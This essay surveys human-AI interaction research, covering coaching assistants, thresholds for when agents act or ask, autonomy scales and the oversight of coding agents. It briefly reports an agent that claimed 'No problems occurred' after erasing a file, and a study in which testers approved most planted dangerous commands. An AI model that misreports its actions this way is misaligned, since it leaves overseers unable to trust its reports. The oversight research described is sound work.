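| Software pays every invoice unless the owner objects | Owner's earlier habits return | Nudge |
| AI's answer appears only after a compulsory wait | Quick acceptance returns | Neither |
| Each fraud alert shows how many such alerts are false | Owner misjudges alerts again | Short-term boost |
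| A lesson teaches the owner to work out how many alerts are false | Owner can still work it out | Long-term boost |
| Assistant gives hints and withholds the solution | Owner can solve similar problems alone | Long-term boost, if it works |

The middle column is mostly prediction, because few researchers have run the test on features like these. The compulsory wait fits neither category. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, require a nudge to be easy to avoid and to leave every option open. That rules out lists that users must choose from and most cognitive forcing functions, even though their effects may well end as soon as a designer removes them.

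The two rows about fraud alerts show the difference between short-term and long-term boosts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 invoices are fraudulent, and the software flags 8 of those and 99 of the 990 genuine ones. An owner who reads that the software catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 10% of genuine invoices may take an alert as near-proof. The counts show that only 8 of the 107 flagged invoices are fraudulent. Presenting the numbers this way helps only with the alert on the screen, but people can learn to turn percentages into counts themselves. In a study that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite, people who learned this from a computer tutorial were just as good at it 15 weeks later.

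The essay tool built by Su and colleagues has been tested in a way that is close to the removal test. When its users later judged short passages without AI, they did no better than people who had used an ordinary chatbot, so there is no evidence yet that the tool is a boost.

### The case for each approach

A company can nudge millions of users at once by changing a default setting, and the users need no time, skill or motivation to benefit. A boost requires all three. Many boosts take only minutes or a few hours, according to Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, but someone who doesn't want to learn gets nothing from them.

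The argument for boosts is partly about respect. A boost needs the person's cooperation, so its purpose has to be visible, and people who don't share that purpose can decline. A nudge such as a default can work on people who never notice it, and it relies on the designer knowing what is good for them. People who learn a skill from a boost can use it for their own ends. For example, patients who learn to understand health statistics can then make medical decisions for themselves (Hertwig, 2017).

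Boosts also work in places the designer doesn't control. An owner who has learned to spot double billing can do so in any program or on paper, whereas a warning about it helps only in the program that displays it.

Sunstein disputed the distinction between boosts and nudges, writing that "some of the best nudges are boosts." He counted warnings, reminders and nutrition labels as "educative nudges", which help people deliberate. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede that educative nudges and short-term boosts largely overlap, but they maintain that long-term boosts are different because they aim to equip people for situations where there is no label. For interface design, this dispute matters less than measuring the effect on users. A coaching assistant is intended as a boost, but it only works as one if its users can do more without it than they could before.

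### How a coaching assistant works

A coaching assistant withholds the solution, finds out what the user already knows, gives the smallest hint that lets them continue, and checks whether they understand.

Suppose the shop owner buys a lamp for $60 and wants 40% of the selling price to be profit. An answering assistant would give the price, $100, and probably explain that $60 is the remaining 60% of the price, so the price is 60 / 0.6 = 100. The owner can then label the lamp and move on.

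A coaching assistant would first ask what the owner has tried. The owner has added 40% to the cost and got $84. This is a common mistake, and the coach can choose a hint to fit it. An owner who had set up the problem correctly but divided wrong would need a different hint. The coach asks what share of $84 would be profit. The owner works out that $24 is only about 29% of $84, and sees that the method is wrong without the coach explaining why. If the owner is still stuck, the coach might ask what share of the price the $60 has to cover. Once the owner reaches $100, the coach sets a new problem: a vase that costs $45, with a profit of 25% of the price. An owner who has understood will answer $60, while one who has gone back to adding a percentage to the cost will answer $56.25 and need more practice.

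The procedure can fail at each step. A coach that misreads the user's mistake gives a hint for a problem the user doesn't have. A user who keeps asking for hints can collect the whole solution in pieces. The coach also needs the right answer, or its hints will lead the user to a wrong one.

AI companies offer coaching as a mode that users turn on. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* describes one that can ask questions, explain ideas step by step and check understanding "instead of only giving a final answer." The word "only" implies that study mode may still give the answer, so it is less strict than the procedure above. It is available on every ChatGPT plan and with every model. When OpenAI launched it in 2025, the mode ran on custom system instructions, which are directions the company gives the model behind the scenes. OpenAI accepted some inconsistent behavior and mistakes so that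 it could revise the instructions quickly, and planned to train the coaching behavior into its main models later.

Anthropic had released a Learning Mode for its Claude chatbot a few months earlier, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*. Anthropic also lists Claude Code's Learning and Explanatory modes, which are part of its programming tool, among the products meant to foster understanding. Google added a similar mode, Guided Learning, to its Gemini chatbot in 2025. The experiments below did not test any of these products, so the evidence for them is indirect.

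### Questions while the AI is present

One small way an assistant can coach is by turning an explanation into a question. Suppose someone argues that a supplier is unreliable because its last two deliveries were late. An ordinary assistant would explain that two deliveries are too few to support that conclusion. A coaching assistant would ask whether two are enough and let the user answer.

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared AI questions with AI explanations. Just over 200 people judged whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid, and those who saw questions were better at spotting flawed statements than those who saw explanations or got no feedback. However, the AI behind the questions was always right, and a leading question from a mistaken AI might mislead people as badly as a mistaken explanation would. People also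 made these judgments with the questions in front of them, so the design is a short-term boost at best. *AI-framed questioning*, a page in Microsoft's library of design patterns, recommends the technique but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them on their own users.

### What remains without the AI

In the fall of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment on coaching in a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). They assigned about fifty mathematics classes, with nearly a thousand students in total, to one of three conditions. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced on a set of problems and then took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops.

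During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. Another had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had a tutoring version instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Its instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

| Average score | Textbook and notes | Plain chatbot | Tutoring chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
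| Practice, with help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

Each figure for a chatbot is the textbook group's average plus that chatbot's estimated effect. The plain chatbot raised practice scores, but students who had used it then scored 5.4 points (17%) lower in the exam than the textbook group. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. The estimate is precise enough that an average exam gain of more than about two points is unlikely.

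Students learned more with the tutor than with the plain chatbot, but no more than they did from a textbook, so the tutor avoided the chatbot's harm to learning but did not provide a boost. Students with the tutor wrongly believed they had done significantly better in the exam, and those with the plain chatbot did not notice that they had done worse.

Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor withheld answers and had the correct ones. The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time when asked for an answer. Bastani and colleagues argue that students were harmed mainly by using it as a crutch, rather than by its mistakes. Their statistical analysis, which accounts for the error rate on each problem, gives this some support. It estimates that a plain chatbot that never made a mistake would still have lowered exam scores by 3.5 points, about two-thirds of the total harm. But that estimate is not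 statistically significant on its own, so it's unclear from the experiment how much of the tutor's advantage came from coaching and how much from accuracy. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would shrink the advantage from accuracy.

Adults learning on the job show a similar loss. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower (about 15 percentage points) and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

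The experiment had no coaching assistant, but some participants used the ordinary one as a coach. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had worked:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
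| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the average for people without AI. Asking for explanations may have cancelled the harm, but these people chose their own way of working, as Liu and colleagues' participants did, so the stronger or keener learners may have asked for more explanations. A fair test would assign people to coaching at random, as the school experiment did.

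Withholding the answer may not be necessary. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people practiced writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples. They put in less effort during practice and then wrote better letters on their own than people who had received personal feedback from human editors. People can learn from a finished letter by using it as a model, but the answer to a mathematics problem reveals little about how to reach it. The paper also cites a 2026 review by František Bartoš and others, and cautions that publication bias and inconsistent methods make it too early to draw an overall conclusion about AI and learning.

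### Learning to direct an AI

In the experiment by Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research, the assistant coached people on what to ask for and then did the writing. Using an AI chatbot and an editable document, 297 American adults wrote two workplace briefs, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid work at a client company.

For the first brief, about half of the participants used a version with two extra steps between their request and the AI's draft. The first panel asked them to specify the message, the reader, what the reader should do, the main objective and the scope. The second offered choices about the analysis, structure and considerations to cover. The AI generated the options in both panels from the person's request and earlier choices. For the second brief, everyone used the ordinary version.

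| | Ordinary assistant | Planning panels for the first brief |
|---|---|---|
| **First brief** | | |
| Time | 16.4 min | 27.8 min |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 3.96 | 4.71 |
| Recalled the topic three days later | 46% | 65% |
| **Second brief, no panels** | | |
| Time | 10.6 min | 10.8 min |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 3.93 | 4.08 |
| Clarity and structure of prompts (0 to 39) | 11.1 | 14.4 |
| Recalled a topic three days later | 38% | 54% |

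The panels improved the briefs, but it is hard to say by how much. On a scale from 1 to 4, an AI judge that saw the text without formatting scored the first brief 0.09 points higher with the panels and the second 0.07 points higher. Human raters, who read a sample of 107 briefs, scored them 0.44 and 0.43 points higher. But the human raters saw the formatting, and people with the panels had used more headings, which may have raised their scores. The AI judge may have understated the difference, since it agreed only moderately with the human raters and used a narrower range of scores.

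The memory result is weaker than it looks. Only 159 people returned for the follow-up, and they had to recall only the topic, not their arguments. The scoring also accepted either topic as an answer for either brief. Some of the advantage on the second brief may therefore come from people who remembered the first one, on which they had spent 11 extra minutes.

The panels passed the removal test, since people who had used them wrote clearer and better organized prompts after the panels were gone. But these people still had the AI, so the skill that carried over was directing an AI, and the experiment doesn't show whether anyone became a better writer. The second brief also came immediately after the first and closely resembled it. No group got a fixed list of the same questions for comparison. Han and Martelaro's design students edited about as much after reading a page of written prompts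 as after hearing from an AI critic, so a checklist might provide much of the panels' benefit too.

People who had the panels rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control, even though they had more controls. Kewenig and colleagues point out that users make the effort at the start but see the benefit only in the finished brief, and often only when they compare it with someone else's. Such ratings also matter to companies deciding which features to keep, as a later section discusses.

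More careful use of AI does not guarantee better work. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) reports on three years of an introductory computing course. When students followed a structured process for using AI, they frequently checked and modified its output, but AI use gave no detectable advantage in essay scores. The average score was 14.8 out of 16, which left little room to improve. Students also used AI mainly for grammar and style, while most of the marks were for reasoning, evidence and reflection.

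### When people only want the answer

Coaching wastes the time of someone who needs a result and has no use for the skill. Five minutes of questions about profit margins is too much if the owner sells one lamp a year and only needs a price label. It makes more sense for an owner who prices new stock every week. If coaching takes four minutes longer than getting the answer, and knowing the method saves half a minute on each later item, the owner recovers the extra time after eight items. An assistant usually can't tell which kind of owner it is helping unless it asks. Deadlines make coaching harder to justify, and some of Kewenig and colleagues' participants complained about having to specify everything up front in the time they had.

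The harder problem is that people can usually switch easily to an assistant that gives answers. In the school experiment, a teacher and another member of staff watched each class to make sure that students used no other websites or applications, so the tutor's results apply to students who could not switch. With less supervision, in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In their next pilot, about 25% still did after explicit warnings. Kewenig and colleagues offered a bonus for the best briefs, but 40% of their participants still pasted large parts of the task's wording into their prompts for the second brief.

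A school or an employer could lock the assistant in its coaching mode. People could then no longer decline the coaching, and the freedom to decline is part of what makes boosts attractive. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that a boost in a compulsory curriculum limits the student's autonomy. Locking the mode would also do little to stop people from switching to a second device or a personal account.

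Changing people's incentive to ask for the answer may work better than hiding it. Students with the plain chatbot knew they would later take a graded exam without help, yet their most common message was "What is the answer?" Their practice scores also counted toward their grades, so copying an answer earned marks immediately. A school could remove that incentive by grading only the exam, but Bastani and colleagues did not test whether students would then ask for hints instead.

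## Mixed initiative and adjustable autonomy

Unlike a coaching assistant, which leaves the work to the user, an AI agent does the work itself, so its designers have to decide who takes each step and when the agent should check with the user. In a mixed-initiative arrangement, either the user or the agent may take the next step. Adjustable autonomy is a setting or rule that changes how much the system does without asking.

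Mixed initiative and adjustable autonomy are both older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if the probability was high, asked the user first if it was intermediate, and did nothing if it was low.

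### Act, ask or stay silent

Let *q* be the probability that the user wants an action. Let *B* be the gain from taking the action when the user wants it, and *C* the loss from taking it when the user doesn't, both compared with doing nothing. The expected value of acting is then

*qB* − (1 − *q*)*C*

Acting beats doing nothing when this is above zero, which means that *qB* + *qC* > *C*. The system should therefore act when

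*q* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If clearing away an unwanted appointment costs four times as much trouble as a wanted one saves, *C* is 4, *B* is 1 and the threshold is 4/5 = 0.8. (Horvitz starts from four utilities, one for each combination of acting or not acting and wanted or unwanted. *B* and *C* are differences between them.)

The threshold depends on the situation. An interruption does more harm to someone concentrating on another task, which raises *C* and the threshold. Someone in a hurry loses more if the system fails to help, which raises *B* and lowers the threshold. An undo button reduces *C*, and if it cut the loss from 4 to 0.25, the system could act at any probability above 0.2.

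The system can also ask the user before acting. Suppose a question burdens the user by *d* in time and distraction, and the user always answers correctly. The system then acts only when the user wants it to, so the expected value of asking is *qB* − *d*. Asking is better than doing nothing when *q* > *d*/*B*, and better than acting without asking when *q* < 1 − *d*/*C*. If *d* is 0.2, the system should ask when *q* is between 0.2 and 0.95.

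| Probability that the user wants the action | Value of doing nothing | Value of asking | Value of acting | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.10 | −3.50 | Do nothing |
| 50% | 0 | 0.30 | −1.50 | Ask |
| 90% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 98% | 0 | 0.78 | 0.90 | Act |

The old threshold of 0.8 now falls inside the range for asking. It applies again only if the penalty for asking exceeds 0.8, because asking is then never the best option. The calculation overstates the benefit of asking, since real users sometimes approve things without reading them (the next section covers how well people judge such prompts).

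Asking also helps only if the user knows the answer. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a system that can refer a decision to an expert should do so when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking, not simply when it is most uncertain. If an agent is unsure which customs code applies to a shipment of lamps, asking a shop owner who has never seen a customs code does not help.

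### How agents ask

An agent can often look for missing information instead of asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each handle one task but share a single person's attention. Suppose an agent needs to know the longest delivery time the owner will accept. An earlier order has a 60% chance of containing the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there, so the first search has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, because each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer, and at some point asking becomes the better choice.

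An agent with other work may have reason to ask sooner, since it can keep working while the person answers. The questions also compete with one another. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that treats each task separately is always optimal. In 864 simulated cases, their coordinated method cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. They assume that the agents know their chances of finding an answer and that the person's answers are always right.

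Agents built on language models usually have no explicit threshold for asking the user, so researchers must infer one from their behavior. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios, such as cleaning up a downloads folder. The models judged a proposed action in one part of the study and had to carry out the task with simulated tools in another. All ten asked less often when carrying out the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks. The reason for the drop is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways; for example, the second never mentioned permission. Still, the drop means that a model's answers about when it would ask do not reliably predict when it will ask during a task.

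Written rules worked much better. When a policy stated which actions needed permission, the three models Pochampally tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time. A shop owner may therefore do better to write "ask before paying a new supplier" than to rely on the agent's judgment of risk.

The form of the reply matters too. Of 227 questions from the models during tasks, 107 needed more than a yes because, for instance, they included an alternative or were about timing. When Pochampally replied with a fixed approval, the agent went ahead after 97.5% of the simple permission questions but only a third of those about timing. If an interface had offered only "allow" and "refuse", users could not have properly answered nearly half of the questions.

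### Scales of autonomy

A threshold governs a single action. Scales of autonomy describe a whole system, and the best-known one comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater machines. In the condensed version that later researchers usually quote, the computer:

1. offers no help
2. offers all the alternatives
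3. narrows them to a few
4. suggests one
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves
6. gives the person a limited time to veto it before acting
7. acts, then always informs the person
8. acts, and informs the person only if asked
9. acts, and informs the person only if it decides to
10. decides and acts alone, ignoring the person

The short lists discussed earlier are at level 3, a single recommendation is at level 4, and an approval prompt is at level 5. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was meant to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that it gave designers no guidance, but the scale in the 1978 report was never intended to provide any.

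Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to help designers choose what to automate and how far. They rate the level of automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting. A shop owner's software might collect and compare every invoice and delivery note automatically, leave the decision to the owner, and then make the payment automatically. A single automation rating from 1 to 10 can't describe that arrangement. A designer would judge each rating first by its effects on the person's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

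Coding agents show why separate ratings are useful. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. It is less certain whether such ratings predict how well people and machines will work together. In a reply to the automation researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

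Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which designers build an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name each level after the role left to the user. Suppose the shop owner wants to travel to a trade fair:

| User's role | What happens | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Owner plans the trip and asks the agent to compare fares or fill in a form | Planning; starting or approving each action |
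| Collaborator | Agent drafts an itinerary that the owner edits; agent looks for flights while the owner picks a hotel | Taking over and handing back work; a shared view of progress |
| Consultant | Agent arranges the trip but asks whether a cheaper fare is worth leaving at 6 a.m. | Ways to give detailed feedback |
| Approver | Agent chooses everything and stops only to log in or pay | Approving important actions; setting conditions for approval |
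| Observer | Agent books, pays and rebooks after a cancellation; owner can read a log | Emergency off switch |

The scale is meant for developers deciding how much to involve users in a particular product. Users may lose the most control in the step from collaborator to consultant, because a consultant may only be able to ask the agent to change the hotel, which a collaborator can do directly.

### Is autonomy a design choice?

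Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They describe one agent at all five of their autonomy levels without changing its model, its tools or the computer it works on. Developers can have a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one work alone on a simple job.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, in real use, worked in each turn before it stopped. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that model capability was not the only cause.

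But the level worth choosing depends on the agent's capability. In the table of probabilities above, an agent whose proposals are right 90% of the time should ask first. If a better model raises that to 98%, asking first loses more than it saves, even though *B*, *C* and *d* stay the same.

Competition adds to the pressure to give agents more autonomy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that business customers using this mode, which replaces manual review of each action, complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). Those who adopted the mode may differ from those who didn't, but a rival whose agent stops at every step still has to persuade customers to give up a gain of that size. A company is therefore much less free than an engineer to choose how much autonomy to allow. Customers also find it convenient to count the hours saved, which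 they see at once, and to overlook a loss of control that may not matter until something goes wrong.

Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an outside body sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. These would ease the pressure only if customers or regulators required them. The proposed test for assigning a level also weakens the separation between autonomy and capability. An evaluator would first run the agent alone, then gradually add help from a user until it succeeded. An agent that stops because its designers told it to consult the user could get the same rating as one that stops because it is stuck.

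### Who does the adjusting

Users can set the level of autonomy themselves. LookOut let them enter their own thresholds for when it should ask and when it should act, and an agent at the approver level may let its user list the actions that need permission. This keeps the choice with the person who bears the consequences, but they must foresee which actions will matter.

The system can also adjust itself. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces the history of adaptive automation and of methods for classifying an operator's mental state, which such a system can use to decide when to take on more work. LookOut used a simpler method, learning how long users spent on messages of different lengths before scheduling anything and delaying its offer accordingly. Claude Code adjusts by stopping to ask for clarification. Anthropic's February study found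 that it did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

Organizations adjust agents' autonomy to suit their own needs. Wang and colleagues describe how customer-service agents at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable follow rules for passing cases to staff, with thresholds the company can change when it is short-staffed. In Horvitz's terms, asking is more burdensome when staff are busy, so the agent should ask less. But the customer bears much of the loss from a wrong action, and a company that leaves this out of *C* will set the threshold for acting without asking too low.

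### Taking back control

Being able to stop an agent doesn't prepare a person to continue its work. Suppose the travel agent gives up after booking a nonrefundable flight, holding a hotel room until 6 p.m. and failing to find a train. Unless the owner has followed the work, they must find out what the agent has booked, what will expire and what it has already tried before they can look for another train, and they may book a second hotel by mistake.

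Automation researchers call this being out of the loop. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley apply the term to deciding whether to accept or reject a computer's actions, as well as to watching an automated system. An owner who only clicks "approve" may therefore be poorly placed to take over, even though every step appeared on the screen.

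One proposed remedy is to leave people part of the job. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested intermediate levels of automation, which researchers had suggested would keep operators involved and aware of what was happening. Another approach is shared control, in which a person and a machine control the task together. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) sets out a debate between this and traded control, in which one has full control until the other takes over. A driver can share a steering wheel with a computer continuously, but most office tasks are harder to share in this way, so an agent needs to make traded handovers easier. It could stop at a point where nothing is half done, then list what it has finished, what it can't undo, what is urgent and why it stopped. When the owner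 hands the task back, the agent has to check what the owner changed before continuing with its old plan.

Poor handovers also affect when an agent should ask. The longer it has worked alone, the more the owner has to read before answering, so *d* grows. If *d* rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in the earlier example, the range for asking shrinks from 0.2–0.95 to 0.6–0.85. The agent then has reason to act without asking at 90%, when the owner knows least about what it is doing. Short progress reports could keep *d* low, as long as the owner reads them.

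### What users do with the controls

At the time of Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

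Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. On this reading, effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, and making people approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasized instead that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Even they let about 91% of turns run without interruption. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns may not reflect closer attention. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once the prompts are gone, they have to interrupt. The percentages count only interruptions, so they could rise even if users stopped fewer actions overall.

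Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and already had enough help in 7%. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings pushed new users toward approving each action. The study reports auto-approval and interruptions as separate trends, so it doesn't show whether the people who stopped approving each action were the ones who interrupted more.

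Some evidence suggests that less intervention can go with good results. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The product was improving over the same period, so users may have had less to correct. In a later Anthropic study of 400,000 sessions, the agent took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and five for novices, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. However, Claude rated both the users' expertise and the outcomes from the same transcripts, so a smooth session might have made its user look more expert.

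The February figures show that experienced users supervise differently, but not whether they supervise better, because nobody measured how many of the agent's mistakes each group caught. The case for stepping in later is also strongest in programming, where people can test and review code before releasing it, as Anthropic points out. With the nonrefundable flight, though, the owner can intervene only before the agent pays.

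## Making an agent's plans and actions checkable

To stop an agent before it pays for a nonrefundable flight, the owner has to know that it is about to pay, and for what. Supervising an agent takes more information than checking a single answer, because mistakes can enter at several points. Suppose the owner asks an agent to reorder lamps:

| What the owner needs to see | Example | Usual device |
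|---|---|---|
| The goal as the agent understands it | 20 brass lamps by Friday, for under $1,200 | Clarifying question |
| The plan | Compare three suppliers, order from the cheapest, file the receipt | Editable plan |
| The next action and its consequences | Pay $1,140 to a new supplier that gives no refunds | Approval prompt or preview |
| What the agent has done | Opened an account with the supplier | Activity log |
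| What the owner can still undo | The account, but not the payment | Undo button or saved versions |

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the type of check to the risk. A log that the user reviews afterward may be enough for ordinary browsing, while a money transfer generally needs a preview or explicit approval. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator already asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

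### Plans that users can edit

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an open-source prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It works like this:

1. If the request is unclear, the agent asks a question.
2. It proposes a plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in the chat, and nothing starts until the user accepts the plan.
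3. While the agent works, a progress bar shows which steps it has finished. The user can pause it or take over its browser.
4. If the plan stops working, the agent writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.
5. The agent asks before any irreversible action. Developers label each type of action in advance. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

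The agent follows the same list of steps that the user edits, so changing the list changes what the agent does. A plan written as a computer program could express more, but fewer people could check it.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the value of a user's help by having a second language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. This simulated user had notes on how to solve each task, and its help raised the share of correct answers from 30% to 52%. In 18% of tasks, the agent had no answer and the simulated user supplied it, so part of the gain may not have come from better supervision. In a study with 12 real users, people edited plans mostly to add their own preferences. Some found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves.

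Cocoa, a tool for scientists (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), also lets the user divide the work. The plan sits inside the researcher's own document, and each step belongs to either the researcher or the agent. The researcher can run one step and correct its output before running the next. For example, they can remove irrelevant papers from a list before the agent summarizes the rest.

Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chatbot. They edited about a third of the steps in Cocoa's plans. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chatbot, but did not rate its results as more useful. They spent 34% of the session just reading the agent's output when using Cocoa, and 54% when using the chatbot. In the lab, most of them gave every step to the agent. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves,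 especially strategic decisions and writing. The studies did not measure whether Cocoa helped them catch mistakes.

Being able to edit a plan does not protect a user who sees nothing wrong with it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights. The agents worked well when the plan was good and the user stayed involved during execution, but plans that merely seemed plausible easily misled people about how far to trust them. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, asking users questions about a plan did not clearly solve this problem.

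Checking an agent's work during a task can reduce how much has to be redone after a mistake. If an agent makes a mistake in the second of ten steps and the user checks only at the end, nine steps may need redoing. A check after step five reduces that to four. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which checks during the task cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

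### Activity logs

A complete log contains the evidence of a mistake, but people may not find it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports on what appear to be the same 12 sessions with Magentic-UI. Participants rated the system as easy to use, yet 16 of the 31 attempts that ran to completion ended in a wrong result. The task with the worst results was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of its 12 answers were wrong. In another task, one participant believed a log entry that showed three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held only two.

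The researchers then tested three kinds of summary with 12 people who had to judge the agent's finished work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable, and the flowchart encouraged this reasoning by showing the process without the details of each step.

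Their final design listed both the requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a last study, again with 12 people, participants found errors faster with this design but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The samples are tiny, but the result suggests that a log shouldn't be judged by how quickly people read it or how sure they feel afterward.

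A log is also only as reliable as its source. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Separate software that recorded the agent's actions would at least have shown the deletion.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, but 58% wanted a permanent log. A log that people rarely read can still be worth keeping in case something goes wrong.

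### Approval prompts in practice

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users allowed 97% of the actions the agent asked them to approve. Users weren't necessarily careless, because most of these actions were probably safe. They also rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they were evidently willing to refuse it.

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check, which can review each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

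The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about 5%, so people reviewing in this way would have been a poor backup for the software. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Habituation, or approval fatigue, would produce such a decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

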